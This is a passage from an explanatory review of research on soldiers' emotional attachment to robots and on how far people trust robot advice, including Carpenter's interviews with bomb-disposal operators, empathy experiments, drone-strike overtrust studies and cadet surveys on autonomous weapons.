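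Her public warnings went further than her findings. In *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (2013), a press release from her university, she said that emotional attachment to something "will affect your decision-making", and that nobody should hesitate to use a robot because of feelings for it. She was especially concerned about future robots that looked more like people or animals. Her chapter *Just Doesn’t Look Right*, which Cappuccio and colleagues cite for the risk, discusses the possible introduction of humanoid robots into bomb-disposal teams, when the US military was exploring such designs. This concern is reasonable, but her participants had worked with tracked or wheeled robots, so their answers couldn't confirm it or rule it out.

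The dissertation itself is more open about design. Carpenter suggests that a robot's shape, speech and behaviour could strengthen users' tendency to humanise it, but that design and training could also weaken that tendency. She does not settle when the features that trigger this response would be useful and when engineers should remove them. Some operators wanted more humanlike machines for practical reasons, and asked for better hands, sight and hearing. Jed's ideal robot was a full human avatar that would let him do everything he could do in person, which is very nearly the machine that Carpenter worried about.

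### Robots and the people who live around them

The stories so far are about soldiers and machines and leave out the people who live where the robots are used. Hoijtink and Tröstl contrast soldiers' empathy for robots with the dehumanisation of local populations. They believe this dehumanisation underpins remote warfare, in which armed forces fight from a distance. On their reading, a story about a colonel who pities a mechanical insect should lead readers to ask which people in the same wars are not pitied in this way.

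This is a criticism of how armies and journalists distribute sympathy, and it can be right even if attachment to robots never harms a mission. It doesn't show that caring about a robot makes a soldier care less about civilians. Bomb disposal also fits the contrast poorly. According to United Nations figures that Carpenter cites, improvised explosives killed 340 civilians in Afghanistan between January and September 2012, so clearing them protected local people as well as troops. Brady said he had chosen the work because it was one of the few military jobs in which "we get to help people instead of shoot people". But Carpenter asked about careers, teams and robots, and her interviews contain little about how participants regarded Iraqis and Afghans.

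### How common attachment is

The well-known stories are few compared with the number of robots in use. Singer reports in *Excerpt from the Book* that US forces had no robots on the ground when they went into Iraq in 2003, but had 150 by the end of 2004 and 2,400 a year later. In 2006 Angle said that robots in Iraq were going out on 600 to 700 missions a day, which would be more than 200,000 a year. At that scale, one run under fire is almost no evidence of the risk per mission. The true number of such incidents could be close to zero, or it could be much higher than the number of published stories, since a soldier who delayed sending a robot because he was fond of it would have little reason to tell anyone.

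Ukraine's forces have since made ground robots a routine part of a much larger war, mainly to carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded, and people still steer most of the machines remotely. Carpenter's interviews suggest opposite predictions about how attached their crews become. Her participants seemed more likely to name a robot they had used for a long time, so crews who lose machines quickly may bond with them less. But her participants also felt affection for robots that had taken risks in their place, and a robot that brings back a wounded friend might inspire more. None of the accounts above comes from a Ukrainian crew, and figures for deliveries and losses don't show how operators feel about losing a robot.

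## Experiments and surveys on attachment and trust

Carpenter could ask operators how they made decisions, but she couldn't observe what the same people would have done with a robot they regarded purely as equipment. Experimenters can approximate that comparison by giving two groups the same robot and presenting it as a character to only one group. These experiments have mostly involved civilians in games and imagined dilemmas.

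### Players who protected a robot

The experiment closest to the stories about Scooby Doo used a game-like simulation. In *Band of brothers and bolts*, Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) tracked how people treated a robot companion over time, instead of measuring their empathy only at the end. Wen explained in *Band of Brothers…and Bolts*, the summary of a talk at MIT, that the researchers used a back story to make players feel for the robot.

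In a press release the following year, the University of South Australia (2019) reported that, in the study, teams with a personified robot were 12% less likely to put it at risk of destruction than teams with a non-personified one. Players who held the robot back achieved about as much overall as the others, but they worked harder and took more personal risks to do it.

The paper's abstract is more cautious. Wen and colleagues give no percentage there, call their results preliminary and conclude that empathy can change behaviour so much that "the ability to fulfill a mission may be affected". The press release describes a slightly different result, in which the protective players were worse off themselves but did as well in the mission as the rest.

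The 12% is also hard to interpret. The release doesn't give the number of participants or specify whether the figure is relative or in percentage points, so it could mean, for example, a fall from 50% to 44% or from 50% to 38%. The personal risks were also simulated, and people may be more willing to sacrifice themselves when they can't get hurt.

Neither the abstract nor the release identifies the players as soldiers. Wen worked at the US Air Force Academy, so some players may have been cadets, but the release calls them "participants" and mentions soldiers only when discussing the implications. Australia's Science Channel dropped this distinction in its article *Troops are putting themselves in harms way to protect robot mates*.

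The back story matters for Cappuccio's argument because he and his co-authors are mainly concerned with movements that soldiers respond to without thinking. An army that wanted to avoid Wen's effect could leave out the story, but soldiers in Iraq made up their own, and a robot that has survived dozens of missions already has one.

### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Nijssen and colleagues (2019) asked participants whether they would sacrifice a single agent to save a group of people from dying. The agent was a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. According to a summary by Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) in *Feeling with a robot*, participants were less willing to sacrifice an agent described in human terms, whatever it looked like.

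These descriptions went far beyond giving the robot a name. According to Radboud University's press release, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), people hesitated when the researchers presented the robot as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions. Anyone who accepts that description has a moral reason to hesitate. Cappuccio is interested in a different case, in which soldiers know that a robot feels nothing and care about it anyway. Neither account mentions soldiers among the participants.

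Nijssen's research also suggests that people can sympathize with a robot more while trusting it less. IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?* reports that adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but its appearance made them distrust it when their own lives were at stake. Soldiers might therefore rely less on a human-looking robot and still be reluctant to abandon it.

A robot's sounds can produce sympathy without any talk of consciousness. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, most people in an experiment by Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud, had no problem shaking a silent robot, but once it made pitiful sounds, they chose a boring task instead. This looks more like the unreflective response that Cappuccio and colleagues describe. But these people only had to put up with some boredom to spare the robot, and a soldier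 might have to sacrifice much more.

### The robot's design or the user's disposition

Schömbs and colleagues objected that people rarely have to destroy or sacrifice a robot in everyday life, so they tested empathy after an ordinary shared task. Their 180 participants, recruited mainly through a university, solved an online puzzle by copying 63 moves that a robot demonstrated on video. Half worked with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and half with Panda, an industrial robot arm. In each group, some participants read a description of the robot as "Charlie", who liked playing board games with his robot friends, while the others read a technical description.

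Participants could then write in a guestbook for the robot, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or move on. Neither the robot's appearance nor its description had a significant effect on this choice or on overall scores in an empathy questionnaire. Of the 90 people who worked with Pepper, 59 wrote or signed something, compared with 52 of the 90 who worked with Panda.

In an exploratory analysis, participants who generally attributed more human qualities to technology reported more empathy, and this tendency explained about 10% of the variation in empathy scores. Schömbs and colleagues suggest that empathy may have less to do with the robot than with the person. But the two questionnaires overlap. One includes questions about whether an average robot has consciousness, for example, and the other includes questions about how the participant would feel if this robot were upset, so people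 who are comfortable talking about robots in this way could score high on both. An effect of this size would also be little help to an army that wanted to screen out operators likely to become attached.

The finding that design made no difference is also uncertain. The story about Charlie did not make the robot seem significantly more human-like, so it was a weak test of what such stories can do. Pepper also scored higher than Panda on questionnaire items about recognising and sharing the robot's feelings, though this was another exploratory result. The petition is a doubtful measure of empathy, because some people signed it to make the robot faster or more efficient. In an earlier experiment that Schömbs and colleagues describe, people donated more towards a robot with a technical description than towards one with a personal story, perhaps because the story obscured what the money was for.

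### Following advice that was random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported a more demanding test of trust in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They put civilians in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each one marking its location as enemy or civilian. Participants then saw one photograph again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

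After participants answered, a robot partner gave its own opinion. The robot had told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes. It did not actually process the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the decision seriously.

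| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% of cases | 66.7% of cases |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

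When the robot agreed with them, almost no participants changed their answer. When it disagreed, participants in the second experiment did worse than chance. People in both experiments still showed some caution, as they were less likely to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy.

Many experiments measure only how much people trust a machine. Holbrook and colleagues could also measure how well calibrated that trust was, because they had set the robot's reliability. Its opinions contained no information, so a perfectly calibrated participant would have ignored them. By that standard, people who changed their minds because the robot disagreed overtrusted it, even when their new answer happened to be right.

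It is reasonable to reconsider an answer when you only half remember a picture and a partner that seems competent gives a different one. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100 on average, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. They never found out whether they or the robot had been right. The experiments show that deferring to a partner can lead to very bad decisions when nobody can check its record. They can't show whether people would have trusted a more accurate robot more, because the robot's accuracy never varied.

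### How much human-likeness added

In the first experiment, some participants sat across from a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw the same robot projected on a screen. Its physical presence made no difference to how often they deferred to it. The second experiment compared three virtual robots. Participants changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that had no human shape, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its opinions as text.

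Human-like conversation raised the reversal rate by about three percentage points, from 65%, and a humanoid body did not raise it further. These results support Johnson's concern about over-reliance but suggest that most of the problem would remain if engineers removed the human-like features. However, the comparison may understate the effect of these features, because even the least human-like robot explained the task aloud beforehand, and participants rated it only slightly less human-like than the humanoid. A plain instrument with a warning light might have had less influence.

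The results also complicate the idea, on which Cappuccio and colleagues rely, that human-like behaviour makes a robot seem more intelligent and so makes people trust it more. Holbrook's participants deferred more to a robot if they thought it intelligent, but they didn't rate the humanoid as significantly more intelligent than the other two robots. In *Feeling with a robot*, people rated the industrial arm as more competent than the humanoid, at 78 against 69 on a 100-point scale. Both tasks called for memory or calculation, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a human-like appearance may matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions.

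They also propose ways to reduce overtrust, such as making users deliberate before they receive advice or providing advice only on request. Such measures worked in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, and most still deferred to it. Extra deliberation also takes time, which soldiers lack in a hot scenario.

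### Cadets who ignored the labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports experiments at UNSW Canberra in 2024. Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. They watched clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips carried text labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and the labels could be right or wrong. The experiments involved no robot, and the labels were not human-like.

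In a first round with 54 cadets, the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the picture had been too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred and darkened the clips for another 27 cadets, and again found no significant effect. The object the person was holding mattered much more. For one set of clear clips, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a correct decision, which was about 94% when the person carried a rifle but only 32% when the person carried an oddly shaped camera. The researchers describe the cadets as hesitant to fire, but this seems inconsistent with the 32% estimate, which implies that they shot most of the people with cameras.

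Holbrook's civilians usually deferred to useless advice, while the cadets seem to have ignored labels that were right only half the time. Military training might explain the difference, but so might differences between the tasks. The cadets could look at the person while they decided, whereas the civilians had to rely on memory. The cadets could also see when a label was wrong, and many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. And Holbrook's robot repeated its disagreement just before the decision to fire, which a label on a screen doesn't do. Only an experiment that gave soldiers and civilians the same task could separate these explanations.

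The cadets' distrust was well calibrated for labels this unreliable. Giving up on the labels after one error could be undertrust if they were right 80% of the time, a rate the researchers suggest for future work. The null result is also somewhat uncertain because the second group was so small. When the clips were blurred, cadets reported in 45% of their responses to wrong labels that the label had negatively affected their decision, although their shooting showed no significant effect.

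### Trust after repeated failures

A study of simulated drone crews also found that experience lowered trust. For *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues recruited 44 people from a US university and the surrounding community and split them into 22 pairs, each with a navigator and a photographer. Their supposed AI pilot was a trained experimenter in another room who typed with a restricted vocabulary. Over ten 40-minute missions, the crews photographed targets while the pilot sometimes gave wrong information or took the wrong action.

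The photographers' trust in the pilot fell between the first and second sessions, while the navigators' trust started lower and didn't clearly change. Photographers had to negotiate height and speed with the pilot, so they may have had more chances to notice its faults. The drop looks like calibration through experience, though Cohen and colleagues measured trust only twice, by questionnaire.

They also counted how often crews wrote to or about the pilot as a person or as an object. Human-like language was less common in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second, but the overall change across the ten missions wasn't statistically significant. The count included "please" and "sorry", so it may partly reflect politeness. If the decline is real, it suggests that trust can influence anthropomorphism, as a machine that keeps failing comes to seem more like a tool. The 2021 papers emphasise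 the opposite effect, that of human-like behaviour on trust.

Cappuccio and colleagues also say that human-like behaviour can make trust more resilient, and they count this as an advantage. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the first point, in which trust fell less after errors if the agent looked more human. Holbrook and colleagues cite a case in which people found a robot that made an obvious mistake and reacted with human-like emotion more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no mistake. Resilient trust is useful when the error was a rare lapse, but it keeps people relying on a machine with a persistent fault for longer than they should.

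### Willingness to serve beside autonomous robots

People in all these experiments worked with a machine, but soldiers may object to doing so before they start. In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. About 800 of them answered questions about deploying in a team that used robots on a combat mission, according to The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with*. Most cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy when the robots had the greatest ability to think and act on their own.

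Galliott and Wyatt connect this discomfort to machines that can use force independently, so it doesn't necessarily apply to every robot. The cadets were also judging imagined teammates, and they might change their minds after working with real ones. Still, their answers are a reason not to generalise from Carpenter's interviews, whose participants steered their robots themselves. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) drew on the cadet survey again and still found only limited data on how algorithmic warfare affects military personnel.

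### Coordination under pressure

The results on sacrifice and overtrust are mostly relevant to the risks of treating robots as human. None of the experiments tested the main benefit that Cappuccio and colleagues claim, better coordination in a hot scenario.

Cohen's crews had to coordinate, and they had limited time to overcome each failure. But they sat at consoles and exchanged text messages. Every crew also had the same kind of pilot, so the results can't show whether a more human-like pilot would have helped. The UNSW Canberra cadets only had to decide whether to shoot, and some complained that the clips were too slow to feel urgent.

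Some researchers have studied teams under more pressure. MIT Media Lab's *Emotionally Aware Robot Teammates* describes humanoid robots that use subtle emotional cues to support people in stressful work such as search and rescue, and reports that these robots improved how the team functioned. This is evidence of a benefit from human-like behaviour, but the benefit comes from emotional support rather than from making the robot's next move easier to predict. Ramaraj, Haripriyan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Social Signals in Human-Robot Action Teams*, come closer to the hot scenario because they study teams that work against the clock under uncertainty, as emergency medical teams do. But they examined the effect of a robot's initiative, which does not require it to move or look like a person.

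Cappuccio has since studied gaze, one of the cues that the 2021 papers recommend. In 2025 he completed a doctorate in computer science at Flinders University. His thesis, *The Role of Embodiment in Human-Robot Interaction*, covers eye contact, gaze following and joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so.

The thesis combines computational models, a literature review and experimental data to argue that designers need to understand attention in both humans and robots. Its abstract doesn't describe the experiments or mention soldiers, and its listed topics include autism, trust and virtue ethics but nothing military. A direct test of the 2021 claim would have to compare how well soldiers under time pressure coordinate with robots with and without readable gaze.
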